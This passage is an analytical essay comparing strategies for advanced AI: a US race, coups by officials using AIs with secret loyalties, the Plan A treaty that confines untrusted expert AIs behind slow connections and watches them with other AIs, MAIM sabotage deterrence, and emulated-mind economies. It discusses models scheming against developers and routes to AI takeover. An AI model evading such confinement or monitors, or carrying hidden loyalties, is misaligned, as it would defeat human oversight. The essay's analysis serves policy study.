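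Katzke and Futerman pointed out that the case for racing assumes conditions that make this problem worse. A short lead is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when researchers have the least time to find out whether their methods still work. If each year brought a century of military progress, a three-month lead could create a military gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War, but researchers would have only those three months for safety work.

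### If the losing side strikes first

Katzke and Futerman accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argued that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. The two countries could limit an attack to data centres and chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles, in the hope that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Others hope the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

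They could find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The rivals might not know how close the US project was to superintelligence, but giant data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

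Aschenbrenner recognized this danger and wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially. His solution is the offer to China, which is supposed to make a last-ditch attack unnecessary. But the offer comes when China has clearly lost, after its best chance to attack has passed. China also has to believe the promise of noninterference. As in Fearon's account of rising states, a coalition that will soon be able to destroy China's nuclear forces can't easily prove that it will keep that promise. Making the offer earlier would give the coalition less bargaining power but might well be safer.

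A race can still be rational for a country that cares only about its own survival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But the example leaves out war and the danger to American democracy. If those added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of building, the United States would do better to hold back.

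To find out whether both sides could hold back, they compared the race to a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, both countries get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table describes this game only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. It gets 10*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so it should hold back if

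*p* > 1/9

or about 11 percent. On these numbers, a little trust goes a long way.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, set here at 2. If it were 9, each country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner fears that any early treaty would tempt someone to break it, which amounts to putting the value above 10. Katzke and Futerman thought it was low, because the winner of a race might still lose control of its AI or its democracy. So the two sides disagree more about how good it would be to win than about whether China can be trusted.

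The value of *p* can change too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that his forecast helps create the dangerous world it describes by leading people to see AI as a matter of national survival. A government that believes a race is inevitable will expect its rival to race, and its preparations will then lead the rival to expect the same. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner may not have caused the recommendation, but his forecast was close to what people in Washington were prepared to propose.

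### If someone inside takes over

Even if a coalition controls its AI and avoids a war, a few of its own officials could take it over. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid AI progress. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to them, insert secret loyalties into AIs that others trust, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

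A single project makes each of these easier, because nobody outside it has an equally good AI for detecting or resisting a plot. In an earlier report, Hadshar and Davidson argued against having just one Western AGI project, mainly for this reason. Alex Kastner's story of the chief executive shows how a merger could help a plotter even if the government ordered the merger for the sake of AI safety.

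Aschenbrenner answers that leaving AI to private companies would be worse, since a chief executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government. The American state has courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. But he also warns that a dictator with an army of perfectly obedient robots would never have to fear a coup or an uprising. The robots in an American army would be just as obedient, and very few generals might remain to refuse illegal orders.

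Amodei's proposals deal with this problem more directly. He doesn't think either governments or companies can safely have sole charge of AI. He would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, possibly by giving judges an off switch, and would ban their use inside the country. These rules could work if they are in place before anyone has a robot army, but after that judges could enforce them only if the robots obeyed.

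Allies could be another check. Forethought's note on AGI and world government argued that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anybody planning it. Forethought therefore favoured a project run by a coalition of democracies, under explicitly temporary arrangements, with benefits and credible reassurance for countries outside. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares such a project with a purely American one and finds that the international project would limit the power of any single country and have more legitimacy. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built a satellite communications network in the 1960s under American leadership.

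Allies can restrain the United States only if they have something it needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. Situational Awareness recommends putting all new computing clusters in the United States to keep them away from spies and hostile governments. That would help the coalition win, but it would leave its other members with little say afterwards.

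The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent. In 1946, less than a year after the war ended, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Britain had contributed scientists and early research, but by then the United States owned the factories and the weapons.

The allies of 2026 have somewhat more to bargain with, because the United States can't yet make the best chips without foreign companies. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* described a US-led group, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel as members, that is meant to protect the supply of chips and the materials for them. But the most capable models are American, and European governments have had to ask for them. In July 2026, Axios' *Trump puts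 allies on notice* reported that the European Union was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Washington had by then begun to license new models case by case, and had already forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of its concerns about the model.

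## Verified treaties and mutual threats keep several powers level

Aschenbrenner's coalition offers China a deal only when the race is effectively over. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, an American president offers one before either country has superintelligence. The two countries agree to develop AI slowly and inspect each other's work. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

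Plan A is a recommendation, so the American government in it makes only good choices. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says that other governments behave as the team thinks they really would, and cheat when cheating benefits them. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the reasoning behind the plan in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

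### From counting chips to handing over the missiles

The deal starts with hardware, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help trace the others. The team estimates that the two countries could find about 98.5 percent of them.

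The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other country is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours put the cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

Existing companies keep training models in these centres. They have to publish their training code and algorithms, but they can keep secret their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The two countries set a ceiling on how capable the models may be and raise it together. Latecomers catch up because they can read everyone else's methods. Axios quoted the plan as calling for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Each government regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

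In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Nobody is sure that these AIs are trustworthy, so safety depends mainly on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. Billions of confined AIs then work on alignment for as long as it takes.

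The economy grows extremely fast during the pause, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Most people live on a dividend from the government. Growth on this scale could upset the balance between the two countries. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, America grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. If they start out equal, then after ten years America's economy is larger by a factor of

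(2.5 / 2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.3

and could crush its rival without breaking any rule about AI. The countries therefore also limit growth to one doubling a year and confine the fastest-growing industries to zones that everyone can monitor.

Around 2040 in the story, when researchers are very confident that they have solved alignment, governments give aligned AIs the final say over the use of force. A president or a Chinese leader still sets policy and makes day-to-day decisions, but if either tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Astral Codex Ten adds that the AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

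### Many governments and one enforcer

| What is counted | During the deal, 2030s | After the handover, about 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that act | Many models, from companies in several countries | Many aligned AIs |
| People or bodies that command them | Governments and the companies they regulate | Governments, on policy only |
| Bodies that can enforce rules on everyone | None, though the United States and China can punish each other | The AIs that control the use of force |

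After the handover, many governments remain, but none can order an attack that the AIs reject. If the AIs act together, they are a singleton in Bostrom's sense, one that provides security and leaves most other things alone.

Different countries' AIs might not act together. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country would probably give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals choose them, and the AIs would settle any conflicts by bargaining. If the bargaining failed, the world would have several armed AIs and no common enforcer. This arrangement depends on an agreement between AIs, like the treaty that Consensus-1 runs in *AI 2027*, but here people would have had years to study the AIs first.

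People also have to trust the governments that carry out the plan. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. The plan lets companies promise not to keep customers' data, but it caps the computing power covered by a full promise at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, compared with 100 billion for computing with no such promise. One commenter added that governments would always benefit more from keeping the inspections and dropping the privacy protections.

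One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that other paths would leave fewer companies and countries with advanced AI. That is a fair point about the number of powers, but other governments would do little to help a citizen whose own government dropped the privacy rules.

The epilogue, which divides up space and gives everyone a share they can sell, caused a separate dispute. One reader responded with an essay against accepting a permanent underclass, "even a rich one", while another doubted that buyers would have enough money to persuade most people to sell.

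### Hidden chips and leaked ideas

If inspectors find 98.5 percent of the chips, a government could still gather some of the rest at a secret site. The Plan A team considered a case where China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's range as 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

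In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project said it expects such a project to be slow because it has about 1/200 as much computing power as open research. The secret site in the story has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research.

How much this slows the project down depends on how much research needs computing power. As an added illustration, suppose that research speed is proportional to computing power raised to some power *a*. If the open projects could reach superintelligence in time *t* by racing, the secret one needs

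*T* = 200<sup>*a*</sup> × *t*

| Research speed rises with | Time the secret project needs to do one year of open research |
|---|---|
| Computing power itself (*a* = 1) | 200 years |
| Its square root (*a* = 1/2) | 14 years |
| Its fourth root (*a* = 1/4) | Just under 4 years |

The team expects a secret project to take more than a decade, which is close to the middle row. In the bottom row, the secret project would finish before the pause began.

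Kokotajlo has a good reply to anyone who believes the bottom row. If a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the huge open data centres could do it in a few months, so racing would be even more dangerous than he thinks. This is a reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

The formula also leaves out leaks. A secret project can read everything that open projects publish, which saves it a lot of work. The *Five counterintuitive insights* post compares three policies:

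| Policy | Share of progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep auditors isolated, with almost no communication | 7% | 0% |

The 38 percent comes from assuming that two thirds of algorithmic progress and a tenth of the model weights leak, and that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to overall progress. These are rough guesses, but they show the downside of the first row, which the plan uses. Secrecy would slow down cheats, but it would also keep outsiders from noticing that a company's methods were dangerous or that it had built a secret loyalty into its AI.

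Worse, someone might discover a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. One reader of the announcement thought this likely and wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing their results. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan already tries to slow research on algorithms. Regulators steer companies towards using more chips instead, since chips are easier to guard than ideas. Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve if American and Chinese inspectors both learned of such a discovery, because each government could then use it without the other knowing.

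It isn't clear that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by much. In an imagined case from the same discussion, an Indian company publishes a paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly smarter than others, though the usual tests don't show it. The American agency responsible for investigating has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it talks to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, there are signs that the method may make models slightly more likely to scheme against their developers. The President would have to threaten other leaders over a small change in a test score. The commenter who invented this case thought that such rules might slow progress by a factor of two at most.

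Dangerous new ideas are a harder problem than hidden chips. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether each new idea was dangerous before other companies copied it.

### If the deal breaks down

In *Five counterintuitive insights*, one co-author worries more about the deal collapsing than about cheating. The post gives about a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on track to. It also cites another co-author's estimate of a 50 percent chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Astral Codex Ten mentions two precedents. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

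If a treaty collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had slowed down. The countries would have spent years building data centres, and a new race would use all of them. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

The plan proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, which lets each country destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If Chinese troops came to seize the American data centres, the staff would destroy the chips before leaving. China could therefore put those data centres out of use without firing missiles at one outside Washington.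 Kokotajlo said that if Canada refused, some other country would probably agree in return for money or influence.

Each country would keep an agreed stock of older computing power, so that both would return to roughly their original positions. But nobody could destroy what they had learned. By then, companies in many countries would know how to build the best AIs, so a new race might have many more competitors than the old one.

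The critic also objected that the plan doesn't say how the two governments would settle a dispute before it got that far, and asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that keep learning on the job. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, so the President calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

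A country might also threaten to destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts could argue for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

One author replied that even a loose arrangement is better than the current situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. In a conversation that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo compared the deal to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. Officials would be in constant contact, as they were then despite Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project. But those allies had a common enemy, and they fell out soon after defeating it. Plan A would have to keep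 two rivals cooperating for a decade against a danger that many people in both countries might not believe in.

The United States and China would also have to agree to start. The team expects China to want a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The critic was less sure, because China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in robots, batteries and electricity. The reply was that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign. Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should have started with American regulation, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing down the American companies would slow down both. The two countries wouldn't need to trust each other first.

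### Sabotage instead of a treaty

States might also stay level without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three argued that the leading AI states are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

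Plan A's threat to destroy data centres closely resembles MAIM. Hendrycks complained under the announcement that the plan hadn't cited MAIM, and the AI Futures Project apologized and promised to add a footnote. The main difference is that under Plan A both countries agree in advance on what can be destroyed and put it somewhere convenient. Under MAIM, the target is usually on the rival's soil, and an attack could start a war.

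A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage has to be. Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect a bid for dominance and stop it in time. Let *V* be what the state would gain if the bid succeeded, and *K* what it would lose if its rivals stopped it, both compared with not trying. The state does better by holding back if

*q* > *V* / (*V* + *K*)

If a state would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, rivals have to stop more than nine bids in ten to deter it. A state that expects to rule the world if it wins, and to lose only some data centres if it doesn't, would be deterred only if it were almost certain it would fail. Rivals could raise the loss from failure, *K*, by threatening to retaliate more widely, but that would make any mistake more dangerous.

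For MAIM to last, AI projects have to stay visible and easy to damage, and a takeoff has to be slow enough for rivals to act. A well-protected data centre or an algorithm that needs little compute could end it. A disagreement about what counts as a bid for dominance could too, since a state might attack an ordinary project by mistake or wait too long to stop a real bid. Inspections would help with several of these problems, and about a third of what Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote about MAIM concerns verification. In practice, MAIM might need something like the first half of Plan A.

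If MAIM held, it would leave the world with more than one power on all three counts: several states, each with its own AIs, and nobody able to enforce rules on all of them. But it has no planned ending, so states would have to keep deterring one another until they found a safe way to build superintelligence together or gave up on building it.

### Building no superintelligence

A third way to keep several powers is for nobody to build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lasting until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. People could still use today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that led towards superintelligence. It would enforce these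 rules on everyone, but its members would remain independent in everything else.

This plan requires less trust in AI than Plan A does, because nobody has to confine billions of expert AIs or hand over the missiles. But it probably needs more time, because humans would have to solve alignment largely by themselves, and Kokotajlo doubts that they could do it in a decade. An agreement with a 50 percent chance of surviving each decade has about an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years and about a 3 percent chance of lasting 50. *Five counterintuitive insights*, written by the co-author, rates a complete shutdown as worse than Plan A, largely because of the risk of collapse.

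How bad the collapse of an agreement would be depends on what chips and factories the countries still have. In the shutdown that the AI Futures Project sketched as an alternative to its own plan, chip factories continue to expand slowly. One reader called this a mistake, since a race that resumed decades later would use far more computing power. Another suggested destroying many of the chips, along with the factories and their machines. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to negotiate again.

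The team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with even 100,000 chips could eventually put a country in the lead if everyone else had stopped advancing. The reader replied that spies would probably find the site and that the chips would mostly wear out within about five years. A secret superintelligence would also have trouble conquering a world with few advanced computers and no robot armies to take over, whereas Plan A's world would have plenty of both.

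## Emulated minds in a competitive economy

*The Age of Em* describes a world where many powers last without anyone working to preserve the balance, because competition is fierce and nobody can organize the world well enough to end it. By contrast, treaties and threats of sabotage keep several powers evenly matched only as long as governments actively maintain them.

To make an em, scientists scan a person's brain, record its cells' features and connections, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model talks and works much as the original person would. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that this becomes possible within about a century, when other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He also assumed that brains stay too complex to redesign, so although ems can run faster or slower and accept small tweaks, they can't rewrite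 themselves into something much smarter the way the seed AI does in Bostrom's takeover scenario.

### How copying brings wages down

Good lawyers are expensive today partly because each one takes decades to raise and train. With ems, a firm could train one lawyer and make a billion copies. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before the book came out, Hanson said that the wage for each job would fall to the sum of three costs:

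wage = *h* + *T* / *n* + *e*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training, *n* is the number of trained copies that share it, and *e* is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The training cost hardly matters once there are many copies. If it cost $1 million to train the lawyer, each of a billion copies would owe a tenth of a cent. The extra pay matters more, because if scientists had scanned only one person who could do the job well, that person's copies could demand a high wage.

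Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an em costs $1 an hour to run and that em lawyers at first earn $10. Each new copy then brings in $9 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will make one. But every extra lawyer lowers the price of legal work. If doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage, copying continues until there are ten times as many:

| Em lawyers, compared with the start | Hourly wage | Gain from running one more copy for an hour |
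|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $9 |
| 2 times | $5 | $4 |
| 5 times | $2 | $1 |
| 10 times | $1 | Nothing |

If clients respond more strongly to lower prices, so that it takes four times as many lawyers to halve the wage, copying stops only when there are a hundred times as many lawyers as at the start. Each lawyer then earns a tenth of the original wage, but lawyers as a group earn ten times as much as before. Hanson similarly expected wages to make up a growing share of the world's income while each worker's pay collapsed.

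Skilled ems wouldn't earn more than others, because the most talented em is as easy to copy as any other. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes his colleague Hanson as reasoning that firms would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

Hanson expected wages to stay above running cost. He estimated that almost all would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems made from a thousand humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available. That would be up to $4 an hour in the example. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), asked whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. At 50 percent, ems could save a third of their pay and eventually buy a large part of the economy. At 1 percent,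 they could save almost nothing, and the original hardware owners would keep most of the wealth.

Rest is expensive too. An em that works 8 hours and rests for 16 needs 24 hours of hardware, which comes to $3 per hour worked. A copy made at the start of the shift and ended after it costs only $1 per hour worked. Hanson called these short-lived copies *spurs* and expected them to do most of the work. He thought ems would see the end of a spur less as a death than as a decision not to remember an afternoon. Instead of being ended, a spur could also retire and run at a very slow speed, which costs little.

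A government could set a minimum wage, but Hanson thought firms would evade it with hidden copies, and that business would move to places without one. Only a worldwide rule, or an agreement among ems not to undercut one another, would keep wages high.

Humans couldn't live on em wages, so they would have to live on investments, which would grow very quickly along with the em economy. Humans would own a shrinking share of the world but still become much richer as a group.

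### A thousand clans and a very short era

An employer who can copy the best person for a job has no reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expected most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, as able and driven as today's Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. In a Q&A for MIT IDE, he said most would be copies of the best few hundred people. All the copies of one person form a *clan*. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, described clans with billions or even trillions of members.

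Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families. Clans lend money, bargain over wages, pay for damage their members cause, and advise members based on the lives of millions of near-identical copies. They also compete for influence in firms and in the few huge cities where most ems live. Hanson expected shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics there and to spend heavily on lobbying.

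Early in the book, Hanson used the history of economic growth to guess how long this would last. The economy of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15, so growth sped up by a factor of 250 and then by about 67. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson got a similar figure from how quickly factories could reproduce their own machinery, and assumed a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

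Each earlier era lasted for roughly seven to ten doublings of the economy. At one doubling a month, the age of em would end in a year or two, and Hanson said little about what comes next. The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so ems would experience the era as lasting millennia, with each doubling taking more than 80 years.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called the monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Two past jumps in growth are weak evidence for a third. But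 if Caplan is right about growth, the era lasts much longer, and governments have time to regulate it, which they don't have in Hanson's version.

### Why nobody takes over

Hanson's main reason is that worldwide coordination is very hard. To keep the em population from growing so large that wages fell to subsistence level, somebody would have to control nearly all copying everywhere, which would take intrusive surveillance. A partial attempt could make things worse, because the clans that found ways around the limits would multiply fastest. He thought human institutions had improved a great deal but were still nowhere near capable of such control.

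He also doubted that any single AI could do it. In the book, software matches human intelligence only after the em economy has doubled many times, and Hanson thought it quite unlikely that such software would "explode in one small place" and take over. He had defended the same position against Yudkowsky in 2008.

Hanson assumed part of this result, though. He wanted a simple baseline from which readers could work out variations, and he assumed light regulation partly because it is easier to analyze. He briefly discussed some variations, including stronger global governance. He was trying to describe what would happen without a special effort to prevent it, so that people could decide how to try to change it. He argued that most ems would find their lives worth living, but he wasn't recommending the scenario as a goal.

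In Hanson's em world, leaders could think faster than their subjects and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of themselves, so he thought strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now. He also thought big cities might fight fewer small wars but more big ones.

Rapid growth is a greater difficulty. If two economies both double in time *d*, and one starts earlier by a lead of *L*, the early one stays ahead by a factor of

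2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

and a lead that means almost nothing today becomes enormous:

| Head start | Leader's advantage if economies double every 15 years | If they double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2% | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.3% | 64 times |
| 1 year | 4.7% | 4,096 times |

Hanson accepted part of this. He told Gizmodo that ems would flourish first in the few places that allowed them quickly, and that these places "would soon dominate the world." If only one place did so and had a six-month head start, it could probably dictate terms to everyone else.

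The calculation assumes that latecomers can't catch up by copying. Copying would be unusually easy here, since a city could receive a million trained workers over a cable. Hanson pointed out that the benefits of England's early lead in industry spread more widely than those of the first farmers' lead, because laggards had become better at copying and economies had come to depend on one another. But he expected the arrival of ems to break that trend, with the gains spread less equally.

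The size of the head start may depend on which technology is ready last. Ems need fast computers, good brain scans and accurate models of brain cells. If everyone is waiting for cheaper computers, the change is easy to see coming and many places can take part. If the cell models come last, the change is a surprise and few places are ready. Hanson recommended speeding up research on cell models, which would reduce the chance of a surprise and of one city getting far enough ahead to rule the others.

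### Copies that would die for one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition among ems would itself lead towards a single power. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Some people already have attitudes that would make such sacrifice easy. In a survey Shulman cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way may not mind ending one copy if another carries on.

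A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

When wages are close to running cost, even a small advantage is enough to drive others out. In the lawyer example, selfish ems end up producing $1 of work per hour of hardware. If members of a superorganism produce $1.20, they can pay up to $1.20 in rent. Once they bid the rent above $1, the selfish ems can no longer afford the hardware they run on.

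The same methods would work for soldiers and police. A superorganism could test one emulation's loyalty exhaustively, staff a whole army with its copies, and replace them all with fresh copies before any soldier had time to change its mind. Shulman imagined one watcher for each resident. These watchers could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

In Shulman's example of a war, each of two powers could destroy the other completely, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism would treat it as routine deletion and rebuilding. If its population doubled every month, it would return to its old size in a little over three months.

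Attacking a rival works much better with two powers than with several. If five equal superorganisms share the world and one destroys another, the attacker is left with a tenth of its strength, and each of the three bystanders is then ten times stronger than the attacker. They could conquer it, which it has reason to fear even if it doesn't fear death.

Shulman's other route to a singleton is peaceful. Two states that distrust each other could agree to limit dangerous technology and let inspection teams with copies from both sides enforce the agreement. The teams could send only short, public messages, and their minds would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take secrets home. Each state could then let inspectors see everything. More states could join until the arrangement covered the world. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* does a similar job, but its makers have to design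 a new mind that both sides trust, whereas Shulman's inspectors are copies of people each side already knows.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain, especially in large groups. The parts of a brain share more values than the members of a family do, and a team shares more than a nation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A superorganism that keeps restarting from the same saved copy avoids disagreement but loses much of that learning. Evolution has also had a long time to make humans loyal to teams, so increasing loyalty further might reduce mental agility.

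Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits anyway. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy will end when the copy can no longer earn enough to support itself. He concluded that organizations of ems might at most be somewhat larger than ours.

His reply is convincing about wages, because in *The Age of Em* every successful clan uses spurs and trains one copy on behalf of many, so these methods don't give any one clan an edge. It is less convincing about armies and treaties, because contracts need a court that can enforce them, and no such court stands above rival states. The inspection treaty also needs very little agreement about values, since each state has to trust only its own copies, and those copies don't have to care about anyone else's aims.

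### A second transition

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* considers how a world of many powers could later come under one. Several powers might remain after machine intelligence arrives, but a second technological leap could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. If ems come first, for example, em researchers might build an AI that improves itself. Bostrom also considers unification by treaty, which would let the powers avoid wars and arms races and settle space in an orderly way.

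Anna Salamon similarly called brain emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a presentation of her joint work with Shulman. One commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested that a multipolar world might become unipolar within decades or centuries. With em researchers this could happen much sooner, because a laboratory of typical ems does 19 years of thinking in a week.

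Running everybody a thousand times faster doesn't automatically favour the leader, because its rivals and their spies think just as fast. The outcome still depends on whether the leader can finish the climb before anyone else starts it, and the extra speed shortens both the lead and the climb. But ordinary human governments, whose officials still think at the old speed, have almost no chance to step in.

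A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 17* suggested that ems might be too poor to fund the research that would bring about a second transition. Individual ems on subsistence wages might be, but a clan can pool the small savings of a billion members, and human investors would have plenty to spend.

*The Age of Em* is better evidence that an intensely competitive world could exist than that it would last, because the book covers only a year or two. A singleton that formed in the third year would contradict almost nothing in it. Hanson's description of that world could therefore be right even if he is wrong to doubt that one project could leap ahead.

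### Who would own the ems

Caplan accepted the idea of cheap copies but doubted that they would run anything. He thought humans would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and ems would dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

Caplan later argued that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves, with little human personality. In his view, most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard ems as human. The humans who make the first ems would choose to copy the brains of humble, obedient workaholics. They could run a few dozen copies of an em under threat to find out how hard it can work, then demand the same from all its other copies. Ems bred for obedience, as farm animals are, would be unlikely to rebel.

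Hanson's answer follows from his account of wages. A slave owner gains the difference between what a worker produces and what the worker costs to keep. In the lawyer example, that difference is $9 an hour at first and nothing once wages fall to $1. Caplan replied in an exchange on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, because owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. This is true, but a docile free worker on subsistence wages would cost about the same.

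Hanson also argued that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and he doubted that torture would improve their work. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would have to expect good treatment, unless someone killed them against their will.

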